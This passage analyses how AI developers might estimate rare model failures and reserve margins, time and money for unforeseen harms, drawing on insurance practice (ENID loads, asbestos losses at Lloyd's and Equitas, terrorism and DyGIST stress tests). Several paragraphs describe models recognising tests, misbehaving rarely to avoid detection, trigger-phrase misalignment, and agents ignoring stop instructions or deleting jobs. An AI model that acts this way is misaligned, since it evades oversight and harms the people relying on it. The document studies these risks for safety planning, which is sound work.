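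Once a search has found an example of a strange new failure, the developer will want to know how often it will happen. Plain sampling is little help if the failure is very rare. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain that when a behaviour's probability is much lower than one divided by the number of samples, the count will almost always be zero. The developer then can't tell whether the probability is one in ten billion or ten billion times smaller.

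Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt. A prompt that produces a safe answer today might produce a dangerous one if a thousand people sent it. They therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour on any one try. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest values, so they forecast how high the worst value will be in a much larger set of prompts. They convert each probability into a score,

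$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

because the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small test and then extend it.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour 0.03% of the time and the worst of 1,000 does so 1.8% of the time. These rates score about –2.08 and –1.39 on the researchers' scale, a rise of 0.69 for a tenfold increase in prompts. If the score rises by the same amount with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour 13.5% of the time and the worst of 100,000 about 37% of the time. A developer that had tested only 100 prompts, once each, would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

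Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the right answer 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasts assume that the test prompts resemble the ones that real users will send.

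Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they studied prompts that make a model write at enormous length, which wastes computing power. In simplified form, their method keeps the tenth of the prompts with the longest answers, generates variations on them, and again keeps the top tenth. After three rounds of selection, the surviving prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original population. They estimated some probabilities with as few as 200 tests. But they built their prompts artificially from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour will happen in real use.

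Working in stages is easiest when a failure comes in degrees, as length does. Many failures either happen or don't, so near misses don't show which way to search. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested ways of producing realistic examples of such behaviours, with frequencies between one in ten and one in 100,000. They collected a billion responses from a very small model to have correct answers for comparison. Methods that needed few samples, such as telling the model to misbehave, gave examples unlike the ones that arise naturally. Training the model on real examples eventually gave better ones, but took about a million samples to match the other methods. No method was accurate with few samples.

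Forecasting methods can't discover an unlisted failure, because they all require a way to recognise the behaviour being measured. But once a tester or user has found an oddity, a developer could use these methods to decide how to respond, such as whether a single strange transcript deserves a launch test or can wait.

### When tests differ from real use

All these estimates assume that the tests are a fair sample of what will happen after release. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, but 1% of real use involves a tool that the tests left out, and the model fails one time in ten when it uses that tool. A billion uses would then include a million failures, more than three times the ceiling from the rule of three, because that ceiling applies only to the conditions in the tests.

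Models can also recognise tests, which Anthropic calls the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases in OpenAI's two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations came much closer to real use on every measure, which is probably the strongest argument for them.

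Anthropic has tried to make its invented scenarios more convincing. In Petri 2.0, a separate check makes the auditor rewrite anything implausible before the target receives it. This check and better seeds together produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Anthropic had no firm evidence about suspicions the models did not state. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also suppressed internal features that might lead the model to believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important tests with and without this change.

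A model might also misbehave only in rare circumstances, like the one with the trigger phrase in the emergent misalignment study. A model that was trying to avoid detection might choose to misbehave so seldom that no test caught it. The rule of three would be useless in that case, because it assumes that failures occur at random. Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do this, but concluded that it hadn't brought out the model's full ability and put no confidence in the results. In its February report, Anthropic assumes that the model may have rare, undiscovered forms of misalignment, and relies on monitoring and other safeguards to contain them.

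## Reserving for events that are not in the data

A developer will miss some failures however well it searches, so it also has to decide how much to hold back for them. Insurers make a similar decision when they set their reserves. Under Solvency II, the European rules on insurers' finances that Britain has largely kept, the core of a reserve is a best estimate, which is the average cost of claims over every possible outcome, weighted by probability. That average has to include losses that have never happened.

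Suppose ordinary claims cost an insurer £100 million a year, and each year there is also a 1 in 50 chance of a new kind of claim that costs another £200 million. The new kind adds £4 million to the average annual cost. But an insurer with ten years of records has an 82% chance of never having seen it, in which case the average in its records will be £100 million instead of £104 million.

Insurers call losses that are missing from their records "events not in data", or ENIDs. They used to call them "binary" or "extreme" events, but the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers' finances, avoids those terms because such losses need not be extreme or even rare. A loss can also be missing because actuaries deleted an unusually large claim as an outlier. They then have to allow for it elsewhere unless they can show that nothing like it could happen again.

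*Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) defines the allowance for events not in data (ENID) as the amount that must be added to an insurer's existing estimate to reach the average over all possible outcomes. The allowance therefore depends on what the estimate already includes. It can be negative, because the missing events can be favourable, such as an unexpected court ruling in the insurer's favour.

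### History, scenarios or a general uplift

Lloyd's of London suggested three ways to calculate the allowance in guidance from 2011, which Dreksler and colleagues reproduce.

An insurer can look back over 30 or 40 years of surprises, such as asbestos, pollution, contaminated blood products and silicone implants, and work out how often they happened and how much each added to reserves. If there were three in 30 years and each added 20%, the insurer should expect to add about 2% a year. This is easy to calculate, but the next surprise may be nothing like the old ones.

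An insurer can also build scenarios by listing possible events and giving each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's examples included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and a tsunami in Florida. Lloyd's thought it would be almost impossible to assign realistic probabilities, and no list can include every event. Dreksler and colleagues still recommend the exercise because it makes underwriters, claims managers and actuaries question one another's assumptions.

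Finally, an insurer can add a general uplift, which raises the reserve by a percentage that isn't tied to any named event. Lloyd's encouraged this method until somebody developed a better one. The uplift is the most relevant method for unlisted threats because nobody has to imagine the event first.

### Deriving the uplift

The usual calculation assumes that the total cost of claims follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. Most outcomes are then fairly close to a typical value, but a few are much higher. Actuaries measure the spread with the coefficient of variation, or CoV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of the logarithm is

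$$\sigma = \sqrt{\ln(1+\mathrm{CoV}^2)}$$

Now suppose the insurer's data show only outcomes up to some percentile *p*. If *p* is 0.95, the data leave out the worst 5%. The outcomes below the cut-off contribute this share of the true mean:

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sigma\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse, turning a probability into a value. To get the mean of the outcomes in the data, divide that share by *p*, since the data contain only that fraction of all outcomes:

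$$\text{mean in the data} = \text{true mean} \times \frac{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sigma\right)}{p}$$

The load is the percentage that the insurer must add to get back to the true mean:

$$\text{load} = \frac{p}{\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sigma\right)} - 1$$

With a coefficient of variation of 30%, σ is about 0.294. If *p* is 0.95, the outcomes in the data contribute 91.2% of the true mean, and the missing 5% contribute the other 8.8%. The mean in the data is 0.912 ÷ 0.95, or 96% of the true mean, so the insurer has to add about 4.2%, or £4.2 million on a reserve of £100 million.

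The table keeps the CoV at 30% and changes only *p*.

| Worst event the insurer thinks its data reflect | *p* | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 7.3% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.95 | 4.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.995 | 0.6% |

The result depends heavily on *p*, the insurer's own claim about how far it can foresee. An insurer more confident in its foresight gets a smaller load, whether or not that confidence is justified. Dreksler and colleagues note that there is usually very little evidence for the choice of *p*.

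Jerome Kirk is an actuary who worked on the Lloyd's guidance. *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016) lists his thoughts at the time, which included "We need to do something" and "Surely it can't be a big number". Early results from market data were 3% to 5%. Lloyd's later said that insurers shouldn't use its figures as benchmarks, and the PRA does not accept a simple percentage uplift without justification.

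Kirk and Krvavych calculated that, with a CoV of 15%, which they call typical, an insurer that adds 3% is implicitly assuming it can foresee only events up to about 1 in 12. Adding 5% implies a limit of 1 in 8. Yet they suspect that most insurers assume they can foresee events up to 1 in 200, which would justify adding no more than 0.75%. An insurer that assumes this but adds 3% is being inconsistent, though it errs on the side of caution.

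They also checked the formula's accuracy. Some actuaries replace the *p* on top of the fraction with 1, which turns the 4.2% in the example into 9.7%. Kirk and Krvavych found that this shortcut can overstate the load by 65% to 350% when the data reach 1-in-20 events. The full formula tends to understate the load, because it takes the CoV from data that lack the worst outcomes and so look less spread out than they should. The understatement can be at least 25% when the CoV is above 35%. Correcting for this in the example raises the load from 4.2% to about 5.2%. A distribution with a longer tail raises it further, to 5.7% in one of Kirk and Krvavych's examples. Insurers can fix errors like these with better mathematics, but they can't use it to determine *p*.

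### Asbestos

Kirk and Krvavych write that most past reserving problems came from events of this kind, and give Lloyd's in the late 1980s and 1990s as their example. Asbestos was a large part of the problems at Lloyd's.

Warnings about asbestos go back to at least 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust had injured workers, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 1906, a doctor, Montague Murray, described a patient who said that nine fellow workers had died. Nobody checked the claim, and *Late lessons from early warnings* criticises Murray for treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that there was no harm. By 1918, many insurers would not sell life cover to asbestos workers, according to the magazine *Prospect*.

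These warnings may look clearer now than they did then. *Too little too late*, a history of Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations, argues that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s, and that connecting the scattered earlier references relies on hindsight. But even if that is right, the evidence existed decades before the insurance losses.

Liability insurers continued to cover American companies that made or used asbestos, under policies that covered injuries from a company's products in general. In the early 1970s, an American court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn Clarence Borel, a Texas insulation worker, about the danger. By 1982, more than 25,000 people had brought claims, at a cost of over $1 billion, according to Equitas' *Report & Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2001* (2001).

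The companies then turned to their insurers. In 1981 an influential appeal court decided that every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and diagnosis had to contribute. A worker exposed in 1950 and diagnosed in 1980 could therefore trigger thirty years of policies, including many that the insurers had long stopped thinking about. Insurance Journal reports that the courts interpreted policies as covering asbestos claims that insurers had not foreseen when they wrote them.

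Forecasters kept underestimating the number of asbestos claims. Johns-Manville, the world's largest supplier of asbestos products, went bankrupt in 1982, and a trust took over its asbestos liabilities. Axiom (2005), a consultancy, compared the forecasts for the trust with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Future claims expected | Total claims received |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 83,000–100,000 | 146,000 by December 1989 |
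| 1994 | 350,000–580,000, from 1995 to 2049 | 280,000 by 1995 |
| 1997 | 450,000–650,000, from 1997 to 2049 | 396,000 by 1998 |
| Mid-2001 | 750,000–2.7 million | 590,000 by 2002 |

Between 1995 and 2002, the trust received about 310,000 claims, nearly as many as the 1994 forecast's lower estimate for a 55-year period. New claims then fell from 101,200 in 2003, the year the trust tightened its medical criteria, to 14,600 in 2004. The sudden fall suggests that the number of claims depended on the rules for paying them as well as on how many people were ill.

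Equitas, which had to pay many such claims, makes a similar argument. The leading medical studies had predicted that fewer people would fall ill by 2000, yet claims on the Manville trust rose by 81% that year. Equitas blames lawyers who screened workers at shipyards, union halls and churches, and filed claims for people with no noticeable impairment. It had an obvious interest in this explanation, but the pattern of claims fits it. Asbestos was a known hazard, and insurers mainly failed to foresee how courts and lawyers would turn it into claims on old policies. In the terms used earlier for safety frameworks, they had the right outcome but the wrong mechanism.

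### How the losses reached Lloyd's investors

At the time, wealthy individuals called Names backed Lloyd's policies and pledged everything they owned to cover losses. They joined syndicates that formally lasted one year. After three years, a syndicate usually paid the next year's Names to take over its remaining claims. If the payment was too small, those Names had to cover the shortfall, and insurers might not know the true cost of asbestos claims for decades (Wilkinson and Hertz, 1998, *The Lloyd's Reconstruction And Renewal*). Lloyd's recruited more than 34,000 Names between 1978 and 1988, and many of them became responsible for policies that other people had sold long before.

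Lloyd's lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. Part of this came from asbestos and pollution claims, and part from the "spiral", in which syndicates insured one another against catastrophes, so the same losses passed through the market several times. Many Names (the individuals whose money backed the policies) sued, and some accused Lloyd's of hiding the asbestos problem while it recruited them.

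In 2000, a High Court judge rejected the accusation of fraud against Lloyd's but strongly criticised managers and agents there for failings and incompetence, according to Insurance Journal's *High Court Decides For Lloyd's in Jaffray Case, No Fraud Found* (2000). Much of the argument concerned a March 1982 letter in which Murray Lawrence, later the chairman of Lloyd's, warned of potentially huge asbestos losses. The agents had no estimate close to the eventual cost, but the judge found that all the underwriting agents had received the letter, as Insurance Times reports. He nevertheless called the growth in claims "startling and unforeseen". Claims had risen from around 10,000 in total between 1973 and 1981 to 24,000 a year by 1990.

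In September 1996, Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, which received a premium of £14.7 billion. Names who gave up their lawsuits shared a settlement worth about £3.2 billion. Although everyone involved knew about asbestos by then, calculating the premium took two and a half years. Wilkinson and Hertz call it probably one of the most comprehensive reserving projects ever undertaken.

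The estimate was still too low. Equitas added £1.5 billion to its asbestos reserves in the year to March 2000 and another £1.7 billion the following year, before discounting for the interest it would earn. It added a further £296 million in 2004 (PropertyCasualty360, *Lloyd's Reinsurer Equitas Reports Surplus Decline*, 2004), £167 million in 2005 (Equitas, 2005), and £128 million in 2006 (Insurance Insider, *Equitas boosts asbestos reserves positive on progress*, 2006).

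### How a 3% to 5% load compares

PropertyCasualty360's *Equitas Boosts Asbestos Reserves By 27 Percent* (2001) reports that Equitas raised its asbestos reserves by 27% in one year. That increase was five to nine times what a load of 3% to 5% would have provided. The accounts imply that Equitas began the two years to March 2001 with asbestos reserves of about £4.9 billion, and it added £3.2 billion, or roughly 65%, over that period. A 5% load would have provided about £245 million.

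Other insurers made errors of a similar size. The rating agency A.M. Best estimated in 1997 that asbestos would eventually cost American insurers $40 billion. By 2001 it had raised its estimate to $65 billion, an increase of more than 60%.

The formula is unlikely to have produced a load that large. Kirk and Krvavych put the CoV for asbestos and similar business at 25% to 70%. Even with a CoV of 70% and *p* at 0.95, the formula gives 12.5%, although it probably understates the load when the spread is so wide. To get 27% with a CoV of 30%, an insurer would have to assume that its data left out almost half of all possible outcomes (*p* of about 0.55), which few actuaries would report to their board.

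This comparison makes the load look a little worse than it is, because a load only has to be right on average. If one line of business in 13 falls short by 65% and the others don't fall short, a load of 5% on every line is exactly right. Equitas's shortfall was also proportionally smaller across its whole book than in its asbestos business. By March 2001, it had added just over £1.8 billion to its total reserves, after discounting, or about 12% of the original premium, which is still more than twice a 5% load.

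Equitas survived partly because it had time. Submitted claims never made up more than 3% of its asbestos provision, and it expected to pay most of the rest many years later. Meanwhile, it could earn interest, settle claims cheaply and collect from its own reinsurers, and its surplus was higher in 2001 than in 1996 despite the asbestos increases. In 2007 National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, took on most of the remaining risk, and in 2009 a court-approved transfer released the Names from their old policies under English law.

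### What an AI developer could hold in reserve

An AI developer shouldn't copy the 3% to 5%. Losses from AI could range from an embarrassing headline to a disaster, so the spread is probably far wider than for most insurance. With *p* still at 0.95, raising the CoV from 30% to 300% increases the load from 4.2% to 73%, and nobody knows whether 300% is high enough. A developer also has only a few frontier models, so it can't count on a dozen good results to offset one very bad one. It needs enough in reserve to withstand almost any miss, so its reserve is closer to what insurers call capital.

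Some of that reserve can be a margin below a capability threshold, so that stronger safeguards begin before a test shows the model has become dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined this margin in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Under the policy, Anthropic tested models after every fourfold increase and aimed to leave room for a sixfold one. Companies can also act when they are unsure whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic turned them on for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra in 2026 for the same reason.

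Developers could use past models to set the margin. Suppose that better prompts and tools raised the scores of a company's last five models on a hacking test by 4, 5, 6, 8 and 22 points in the year after release. The average rise is 9 points. If the threshold is 80, a margin of 9 means acting at 71, which would have been too late for one of the five models. A margin of 22 means acting at 58, which would have been early enough for all of them but would also delay more models that turn out to be harmless. Five models are too few to settle the question, but they are more evidence than insurers usually have for *p*, and publishing the record would let outsiders check the choice of margin.

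A safety margin on a hacking test helps with an unlisted threat only if that threat depends on hacking ability. It could help with a new kind of cyberattack, for example, but not with flattery. A margin on a broader ability, such as working alone for long periods, would protect against more threats, but Anthropic's early autonomy threshold showed how hard it is to decide where to set such a limit.

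A developer could also reserve time by leaving several weeks free between its last planned test and the launch. Testers could use those weeks without having to name a harm. OpenAI's testers could have used such a period to find out why GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI took just under four weeks to go from its first warning to releasing Astra, and it already had a threat model and thresholds for cyberattacks. An unlisted threat would probably need longer, since staff would first have to work out what it was. Some of the time should come before wide internal use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review at that stage.

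A company that holds weeks in reserve before each launch risks letting competitors launch first, but if its teams can start on the next model during the wait, the delay will stay at a few weeks instead of growing with every release. The larger practical problem is that product managers will want to use the free weeks for late features. Unless they need someone else's permission to do so, the reserve will be gone before a tester asks for it.

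Developers also need staff who are free to investigate. Suppose one team handles unexpected problems, which arrive at random and take an average of a week each to resolve. Under the standard queueing formula, if the team is busy 70% of the time, the average wait before it starts on a new problem is just over two weeks. If the team is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 19 weeks. The team's idle time is its reserve for unexpected problems, though a manager may see it as waste. The team could take urgent cases first, but it is difficult to recognise which cases are urgent before anyone understands them.

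### Money and self-insurance

A company self-insures when it keeps its own money to pay for losses instead of buying insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new risks from AI, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside money from investors and had discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was partly using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Commercial insurance is limited, and some insurers have started to exclude AI losses.

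The report shows that both companies were thinking about large lawsuits, mainly over copyright and harm to users, but not that either had a fund for failures nobody has described. The amounts are small beside the harms defined as severe in OpenAI's own framework. A $300 million policy would cover 0.15% of $200 billion in damage.

Accounting rules also make it difficult to reserve for an unlisted threat. In general, an American company can record a liability for a possible loss only if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate its size. An unlisted threat meets neither condition, so a developer that wanted to prepare for one would have to keep extra capital, put cash into a restricted fund or pay it into an insurer that it owns.

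The fund's assets would also matter. Shares in the developer, or promises of more money from its investors, could lose most of their value in the same disaster that produced the claims. Equitas had a similar weakness at the start. Its assets included large sums owed by other reinsurers, and the rating agency Moody's calculated that a 10% write-off of these debts would wipe out Equitas's capital. Government bonds would be safer, though they earn less than the developer hopes to make by spending the money on computers.

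Even a modest fund could compensate people without making them wait for a court case, and pay for unbudgeted emergency work. A developer could also charge projects more when their risks are less well understood, much as the ENID load in a premium makes poorly understood business more expensive. A team planning to give a model new powers would then pay more until it had tested them, which would give it a financial reason to learn about the risks.

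### Harm that money cannot repair

Money can't undo deaths. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually kills within two to three years of diagnosis, so even a fully funded Equitas would often have paid the families of people who had already died. If an AI system helped to cause an epidemic, a compensation fund would have the same problem on a larger scale. In the most extreme cases, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, there might be no claimants or courts.

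A fund also does little to deter companies from risking disasters of this size. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its total value, further damage costs its shareholders nothing. Managers may even treat the fund as permission to go ahead, because they believe they have already paid for the damage.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to margins and time, because developers use them before the harm happens. With a margin, they can put safeguards in place while a model is still too weak to cause a disaster. With a delay, they can keep a dangerous model from the public while staff work out what is wrong. The objection partly applies to free staff, who can prevent harm if they find the problem before release, or if the harm builds slowly enough to stop, as it did with some users' delusions. They can do much less about a fast attack, or about a model whose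 weights (the files needed to run it) anyone can already download.

A developer that worries mainly about irreversible harm should therefore put its margins and spare time first and treat the fund as a supplement. These reserves will also need protection from the developer. Moody's thought that Lloyd's might have set weaker reserves for Equitas because it needed angry Names to accept the deal, and a developer choosing its own margin while racing to launch is under similar pressure. Equitas at least had outside auditors, who qualified their report on its accounts because the liabilities were so uncertain. The EU's code of practice asks developers to build in safety margins, but a margin of time or staff doesn't appear in audited accounts, so a developer could use it up without anyone outside noticing.

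## Stress tests built on invented scenarios

Reserves help only if they are large enough. Insurers check this with stress tests, in which they invent disasters and work out what each would cost. In a reverse stress test, an insurer assumes that it has already failed and works back to events that could have caused the failure.

A stress test can cover losses that have never happened, because an invented disaster doesn't have to resemble anything in the claims records. But somebody still has to think of the disaster, just as AI developers have to think of a threat before they can write a threat model for it. A stress test therefore helps with unlisted threats mainly when it exposes a weakness that would matter in other disasters too. Four designs do this in different ways.

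| Design | What goes in | Who computes what | What it can reveal about other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's realistic disaster scenarios | A largely fixed set of disasters, repeated every year | Each insurer in the market estimates its losses, and Lloyd's adds them up | Whether too much business depends on one place or industry |
| US Treasury's terrorism data call | One new, detailed attack a year | Insurers estimate their losses and how much the government would pay | Gaps in what insurers know about the things they cover |
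| Bank of England's DyGIST | Several disasters over three weeks, kept secret until they "happen" | Insurers estimate losses and plan a response as news arrives | How well a company copes with surprise |
| Reverse stress test | The company's own failure | The company looks for causes | Weaknesses that several safeguards share |

### Lloyd's and the value of repetition

Lloyd's has used realistic disaster scenarios since the 1990s. It describes events in detail, such as a hurricane hitting Miami or an earthquake in California, and the companies that manage its syndicates estimate what they would pay before and after reinsurance. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that 57 underwriting firms took part in Lloyd's 2023 scenario exercises, which covered climate, terrorism and cyber risks.

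The main scenarios change little from year to year, so Lloyd's can compare the results. If a syndicate's estimated loss from the Miami hurricane rises from £40 million to £70 million while its total premiums barely grow, it has moved a lot of business into south Florida. That concentration would also matter in a flood, a riot, a chemical leak or a disaster that nobody at Lloyd's has thought of.

A developer could do something similar with a fixed accident, such as every copy of its latest model giving unreliable answers for six hours. It could estimate how many hospitals, banks and power companies the accident would affect and how quickly they could switch to working without the model. The estimate wouldn't depend on what caused the fault. If it tripled between one model and the next, the developer would know that any widespread failure had become more dangerous.

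People learn to pass a fixed scenario. A syndicate can buy reinsurance that closely fits the Miami hurricane and remain exposed to a storm that takes another path. Lloyd's has also asked for reports of large exposures that its standard scenarios miss. This helps, but it relies on each company to think of them.

### September 11 and terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism without mentioning it. Insurers neither excluded the risk nor charged for it, because attacks in the United States had cost them little. They had some warning, since the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center had cost them about half a billion dollars.

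The attacks of September 11 cost insurers more than $30 billion, the largest insured loss up to that time. Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders that the industry had made "a fundamental underwriting mistake" by focusing on experience (what insurers had paid in the past) instead of exposure (what they would have to pay if something happened). An insurer could have added up the buildings, workers and businesses it covered in a few blocks of Manhattan without predicting the attacks.

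Before the attacks, few insurers had considered whether two aircraft hitting two towers would count as one event or two. The leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of cover for each event. Insurers had agreed to different wordings, and in 2004 one jury decided that the attacks were one event for some insurers, while another jury decided that they were two for others. The leaseholder could therefore claim up to about $4.6 billion. As with COVID-19, the size of the loss depended partly on wording that nobody had checked against such an event. An invented scenario with two explosions might have prompted somebody to check.

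Reinsurers had borne much of the cost, and most excluded terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal in January 2002. That left ordinary insurers with a risk they couldn't pass on, so they asked state regulators for permission to exclude it too. By February, 45 states had agreed. Owners of prominent buildings struggled to find cover, and some lenders were reluctant to finance new ones.

Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to commercial customers, and the government shares the largest losses. Under the current terms, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums. The government then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's losses are large enough. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million,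 for a total of $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. If the industry's total losses are below a legal limit, the Treasury must later recover some or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial policies.

In 2016 the Treasury began an annual data call to find out what all this might cost. Since 2017, insurers that earn at least $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover have had to take part. The Treasury's insurance office writes a scenario, and insurers estimate the losses that they and the government would each bear. An outside company then combines the answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals. According to Carpenter and colleagues, at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. More than 700 may have taken part in 2017.

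The scenarios are specific. In the 2024 data call, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at 11 a.m. on a named street corner in Atlanta. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business, and medical costs for every insured worker in the area. In the 2026 data call, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore its service.

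An insurer can't answer such questions unless it knows which buildings and workers it covers in the area and what its policies say about contamination. If it has to guess, it has found a problem that would also matter after an industrial accident. The totals can also expose problems with the scheme itself. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion, more than twice the scheme's legal cap of $100 billion a year.

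In the data call, insurers estimate what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. They have also had little opportunity to check their estimates, since the Treasury did not officially recognise any attack as terrorism under the Act in its first two decades. Moody's, which analyses financial risk, is developing a tool to help insurers sort their losses into the Treasury's categories. The tool would save work, but if hundreds of insurers relied on it, agreement between their estimates would be weaker evidence that they were accurate.

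### Three weeks without a script

Insurers in the Treasury's exercise know what has happened before they start calculating. The PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, removed this advantage in its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test, or DyGIST. It chose 25 insurers representing over 80% of the British general insurance market. The Bank announced in advance that the insurers would see the final scenarios only during the live exercise.

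That exercise ran from 5 to 27 May 2026, and the insurers received new information every week (Alfon, 2026, *DyGIST 2026*). They faced an earthquake on the American West Coast, a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, a British windstorm, floods in Europe, a fall in financial markets and a ransomware attack that stopped work at manufacturers. They had to estimate their losses, revise the estimates as details arrived, and explain what they would do. The PRA also used the exercise to test how it handles a crisis, according to the consultancy Barnett Waddingham.

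The PRA published its findings on 23 November. No insurer fell below the required capital, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The market fall did the most damage, reducing the industry's capital from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Without emergency measures, however, the combined events would have pushed most of the insurers beyond the limits they set for themselves.

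Reinsurance covered about 72% of the losses from the insured disasters, so insurers paid about £28 of every £100 in claims. If reinsurers had paid just half of what they owed, the insurers' share would have risen to about £64. Reassuringly, the PRA found that no single reinsurer carried more than 10% of the industry's losses from any one event. But some insurers shared their reinsurance with sister companies that might need it at the same time, and some expected money from a parent company. The PRA did not test whether the parents could afford to help.

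An insurer that depends on its parent will be in trouble after any disaster that hits the whole group, whether or not the PRA has thought of it. DyGIST's findings about shared reinsurance and emergency money therefore apply much more widely than its loss estimates, which are specific to the events in the test.

For the cyberattack, insurers gave widely varying loss estimates and relied heavily on judgement, partly because they didn't know enough about their customers' technology and suppliers. The PRA has since told cyber insurers to check whether brokers can give them detailed enough data (Hughes, 2026, *Regulator urges cyber insurers to check broker data flows*). That data would help with any failure that spreads through a shared supplier, including a faulty AI model.

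Many insurers disliked the exercise. Seers and Tinson (2026), in *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*, report that some had to cancel staff leave and bring in experts at short notice. A trade body called so many disasters in such a short time "very unlikely". This objection is fairly weak, because the PRA needed an unusual month to see how companies coped with several demands arriving at once. The burden on insurers is a better objection. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance stress test before 2029, so it will be slow to find out whether anyone has improved.

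DyGIST was also artificial in ways unrelated to the disasters. According to KPMG (2026), insurers couldn't consult the market data they would have in a real crisis, and the PRA didn't test how they would deal with customers' reactions. KPMG thought companies that had rehearsed seemed better prepared. It sells help with rehearsals, so it has an interest in saying so, but the PRA similarly found that insurers generally managed better if they called in specialists early and had made clear who was responsible for what.

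An AI developer could run its own version in a week. On Monday, a customer reports that some agents are ignoring instructions to stop. On Tuesday, a second customer reports missing files. On Wednesday, staff discover that nobody kept monitoring records for the service both customers use. The organisers would measure how long staff took to identify everyone affected and to find someone with authority to restrict the model. Those times would matter for almost any unlisted threat. A drill like this might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's monitoring records before an agent deleted many computing jobs.

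### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, turns the Treasury's exercise into a general method for estimating catastrophic risk from AI. It divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves a catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one. If it later happens, it moves to the observed group.

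In each round, an agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, including who acts, in what order, and where someone could have stopped it. It gives the story to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how often such an event will happen (*λ*) and how much it will cost on average if it does (*ξ*). The agency combines their answers with estimates for real events, publishes the result, and writes another story.

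The expected annual loss from one kind of catastrophe is *λξ*. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who takes no part in the exercise and notices only a share *π* of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

$$(1-\pi)\lambda\xi$$

An event that happens once a century on average, at an average cost of $50 billion, has an expected loss of $0.5 billion a year. If the analyst notices only a fifth of that loss (*π* = 0.2), the estimate will be $0.1 billion a year, which is $0.4 billion too low. With several kinds of catastrophe, the total error is the sum of the errors for each kind.

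The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary. If the catastrophe always costs exactly $50 billion, annual losses have a standard deviation of $5 billion, but the analyst would calculate about $2.2 billion. Even the right average can mislead someone who has to pay, because the loss is zero in a typical year and a hundred times the average in a bad one.

Carpenter and colleagues find that the exercise is most valuable in its early rounds, before other analysts start to notice the same risks. They recommend continuing for as long as another round is worth more than it costs, counting both better estimates and any ideas for preventing the catastrophe. In one of their stories, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Even if the estimate of the damage is poor, a reader can look for steps where somebody could have intervened, such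 as the request to the model or the use of a laboratory.

### What the model leaves out

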